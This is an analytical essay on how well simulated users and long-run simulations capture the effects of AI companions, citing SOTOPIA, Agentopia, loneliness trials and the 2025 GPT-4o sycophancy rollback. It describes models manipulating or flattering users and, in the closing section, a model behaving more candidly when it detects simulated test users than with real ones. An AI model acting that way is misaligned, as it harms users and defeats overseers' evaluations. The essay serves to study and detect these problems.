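The scores were near-perfect because the scenarios came in random order, so a character could do well in most of them without remembering anything. The researchers therefore wrote five harder scenarios that built on earlier episodes. In one, a character wants a trivia answer from a friend on the opposing team, having once helped that friend in the same situation. In another, a character feels neglected because an old friend now spends her time with someone new.

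| Player | Believability | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 1.5, summaries | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1, summaries | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2, summaries | 8.2 | 6.7 |

The models' goal scores fell sharply when these scenarios began, while people's scores did not. Summaries raised GPT-4o's score by only one point, so it evidently made little use of them. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and an agreeable partner may have contributed to their success. One human player needed to borrow $3,000 and remembered that her friend, a designer, had many drawings to finish. She offered to help with them and received $2,000, whereas the model playing the friend would usually have offered $500.

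In the trivia scenario, a human player reminded the friend of the earlier favor and got the answer. The player used memory skillfully but treated the favor as a debt, which is closer to what Earp and colleagues call transaction than to care. The goal score rewards any tactic that achieves the goal, so a model trained on it could learn to use information about Ruth to change her mind, whether or not the change is good for her.

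Goel and Zhu also tracked SOTOPIA's other scores, including the relationship score, and found that they varied little from episode to episode. The relationship score rates the change during a single encounter. If it stays positive and flat for 40 episodes, the two characters have grown closer by the same amount in each one, which is rare in real friendships.

### A hundred agents over ten years

*Agentopia* (2026) simulates 10 years in a community of 100 language-model agents. The agents plan their weeks, arrange to see each other, carry out activities, and write diaries. Another model runs the environment, supplying public events and encounters, deciding how activities turn out, and updating the agents' profiles once a year.

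The simulation in *Agentopia* covers a long time in little detail. One full run simulates 100 agents for 10 years and takes 567,000 calls to a language model, according to a summary of the paper. That is about 11 calls for each week of an agent's life, including the calls that run the environment.

Its "life reward" is a score meant to reflect human well-being. The framework tracks each agent's vitality and four kinds of fulfillment, including mood, and a subjective part of the reward depends on fulfillment. The model is trained by rejection sampling, which fine-tunes it on the simulated histories with high rewards, much as SOTOPIA-π did with single episodes.

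A reward that covers years can in principle capture consequences that don't appear in a single conversation. If an agent flatters a friend into a bad investment, the friend can lose the money, find out why and stop calling. But the life reward measures only the well-being of the agent whose behavior is being reinforced. The friend's loss lowers the reward only if it also hurts that agent, so the reward favors agents who live well and are well liked, including some who are charming but selfish.

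After training, 24.2% more of the other agents respected the trained agents and 15.9% more liked them. The trained model also scored 15.6% higher on CoSER Test, a role-playing benchmark. It gained most in seeming human (23.7%) and staying true to the character (16.4%). These gains are evidence that something learned in the simulated community carried over to a different task, and they may also make the model a better simulated user. But playing a character well is a different skill from treating someone well, and a model that convincingly played a bad friend would also score highly for staying true to the character.

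### What came from human lives

In their main results, neither project compared its long relationships with records of real ones. The human players in Lifelong SOTOPIA were acting out invented friendships, and the agents in *Agentopia* got their social feedback from other agents. Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, reports that the *Agentopia* paper acknowledges this second limitation, and that its environment and numerical systems are hard to align with real societies. An agent that more of its peers like has therefore become more likable to language models. The results don't show whether people would also like it more, or whether a high life reward corresponds to a life that a person would call good.

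Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, built a small independent version of the framework and simulated five agents sharing an apartment for about a year. Luo ran the simulation three times, using a small model on a single graphics card, and added a score of this kind for mental health. It ranges from 0 to 100 and starts at 70. Gratitude and recognition raise it, while conflict, rejection and loss lower it. In all three runs, every agent finished at 70 or above, and the average was 87. This seems too positive for a year of shared living, and it resembles the simulated patients who recovered too fast. Luo points out that the score has no medical or psychological validation. Because the model is so small and the setup so different, the results also reveal little about the original *Agentopia*.

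Repetition is another problem with long simulations. Li had eight language models each invent 40 days of events for a character and sorted the events into categories of action. Within rolling five-day windows, 95% to 98% of the actions were repeats on average, and every model had passed 90% by the eleventh day. The model reads all the earlier events before inventing the next one, which keeps leading it to repeat what the character has already done. Relationships were also hard to sustain in a separate three-year simulation.

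People's days are repetitive too, so these percentages would be more informative if compared with real diaries. Li is also developing a commercial system to reduce the problem. Still, if a simulated decade mostly repeats the same week, a model trained on it gets far less than a decade's experience of long relationships.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

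On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. The researchers controlled which chatbot people got but not how long they talked to it, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found effects in both directions.

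Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or thought of it as a friend, were more dependent on it at the end. This is again only a correlation, but a developer training a model to be a good friend would probably count trust and friendship as signs of success.

The comparison between text and voice is more awkward for anyone who scores transcripts. Automated classifiers rated the chatbot's messages, and questionnaires measured how people were doing after four weeks. In the last three rows, a negative number means a better result than with text, for people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time:

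| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic messages | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Messages validating feelings | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Loneliness | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who used the text chatbot ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice, though a judge reading the transcripts would presumably have preferred the text chatbot. It was the most empathetic, and it ignored users' boundaries in only 3.2% of messages, compared with 14.2% for the engaging voice.

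The trial shows that the people with the most supportive transcripts aren't necessarily the ones doing best a month later. It doesn't show that empathy caused harm, because text and voice differ in many ways, the differences in outcomes were small, and the advantage of voice disappeared among heavy users. Adjusting for time spent chatting also complicates the comparison, since people with a voice chatbot chose to talk to it for longer.

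Intimate conversation wasn't the main source of dependence either. People assigned to personal topics became less dependent than those who could talk about anything, although they were slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. The way dependence was measured may explain some of this, since, according to the scoping review, certain scales may not distinguish emotional attachment from practical reliance on a tool.

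### Companions, word games and two weeks without AI

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, by a modest 0.20 standard deviations on average. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, possibly because people answered the same questions every day. After their sessions, chatbot users were clearly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

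A longer trial found no such benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

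The absence of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. If the two groups were about equal in size, a trial this large would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, twice the drop the earlier study measured after each session. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is also modest compared with how much some people use companions.

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and interacted more with other people. Participants knew what they were giving up, which could have influenced their answers, but having the control group also give it up for a day should have reduced this problem.

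These participants mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that AI replaces occasions for contact with other people, as might happen when someone asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet instead of a colleague. If so, training the assistant to be a better friend wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing went wrong in the conversation about the spreadsheet.

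The two trials are compatible. Adding a short daily chat may do little, while removing an established habit frees time and leads people to spend more of it with each other.

### Better every evening, lonelier by the end of the month

Suppose a woman talks to a companion app every evening. Each conversation lowers her loneliness by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but the relief is gone by the next day. Meanwhile, she calls her sister less often, and her usual level of loneliness rises by 0.2 points a day. After 28 days she is

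28 × 0.2 = 5.6

points lonelier than before. All 28 conversations improved her mood, so a simulator that scores its own mood would have rewarded every one of them. The numbers are invented, but an effect of this kind would be consistent with both the relief after single sessions and the results of giving up AI.

Attachment also takes time to develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user by altering its internal activity, and treated saying goodbye to the chatbot as a sign of attachment. The chatbot's behavior affected how often people said goodbye when they talked to it repeatedly, but had no detectable effect in a study with a single exposure. People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot also became 5.8 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship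 in future. Testing such a chatbot only in single sessions, even with real people, would have missed the change in goodbyes.

The way a user sees a chatbot can also change over time. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. The same remark may influence a user more by then, so a simulator that starts every episode with a stranger can't teach a model how its influence grows.

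Real users also decide how often to come back, while simulated ones appear whenever the developer starts an episode. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user talked to ChatGPT about five times as long as the average participant, and the heaviest users tended to be doing worst. If people give feedback in proportion to how much they talk, these users have the most influence on a model trained on that feedback.

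Developers could test long simulations against the experiments with people. They could give the inhabitants of a simulated community a chatbot for four weeks, then take it away from some of them. If the simulation is accurate, the inhabitants should feel better after single conversations without becoming much less lonely over the month, and those who lose the chatbot should spend more time together. A simulator trained on reports of these experiments could reproduce the results without modeling the behavior behind them, so the best test would be a trial whose results aren't public yet.

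### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how user feedback can mislead a developer. On April 24, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

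Before release, the model did well on prepared sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings came from real people, so none of this is direct evidence about simulated users. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. The episode does illustrate a human vulnerability, and a perfect simulation of the same users would have approved of the same model. It also shows a limit of testing with real people, because the trial measured only whether they liked the model at the time.

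In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it may not help with dependence, since someone who relies on a chatbot every evening may be satisfied with it for years.

### When the model can tell who is simulated

Before releasing a model, a developer could look for such problems by having it hold long conversations with simulated users, including some who grow attached to it or want approval for a bad plan. This would be quicker than a four-week trial and would put nobody at risk. But the results would apply to real users only if the model treated them the same way as simulated ones.

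The model has plenty of information to tell simulated users from real ones. Even a simple classifier was usually right in the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, and the targeted-manipulation experiments showed that training can teach a model to sort users by how they talk. Developers have to test whether their particular model does this with simulated users.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of simulated users and 90% of real ones. It is candid in 95% of conversations when it takes the user to be simulated and in 60% when it takes the user to be real. Its rate of candor in the test is

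0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

while with real users it is

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%

Running more simulated conversations would make the first figure more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

This can happen even if the model isn't trying to pass a test. If it learned candor only with simulated users who write long, polite messages, it may have learned to be candid only with people who write that way. It would then look candid in any test with similar simulated users but be less candid with someone who writes "Fine."

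To find out, the developer can measure the same behavior in real conversations. If the model is less candid there, it may be recognizing simulated users, or real users may be harder to be candid with. To separate these explanations, the developer can keep the situation fixed and change only how the user writes. If the model warns Ruth about the hidden savings when her message reads like a simulator's, but not when the same facts come in a real person's words, the wording caused the difference.
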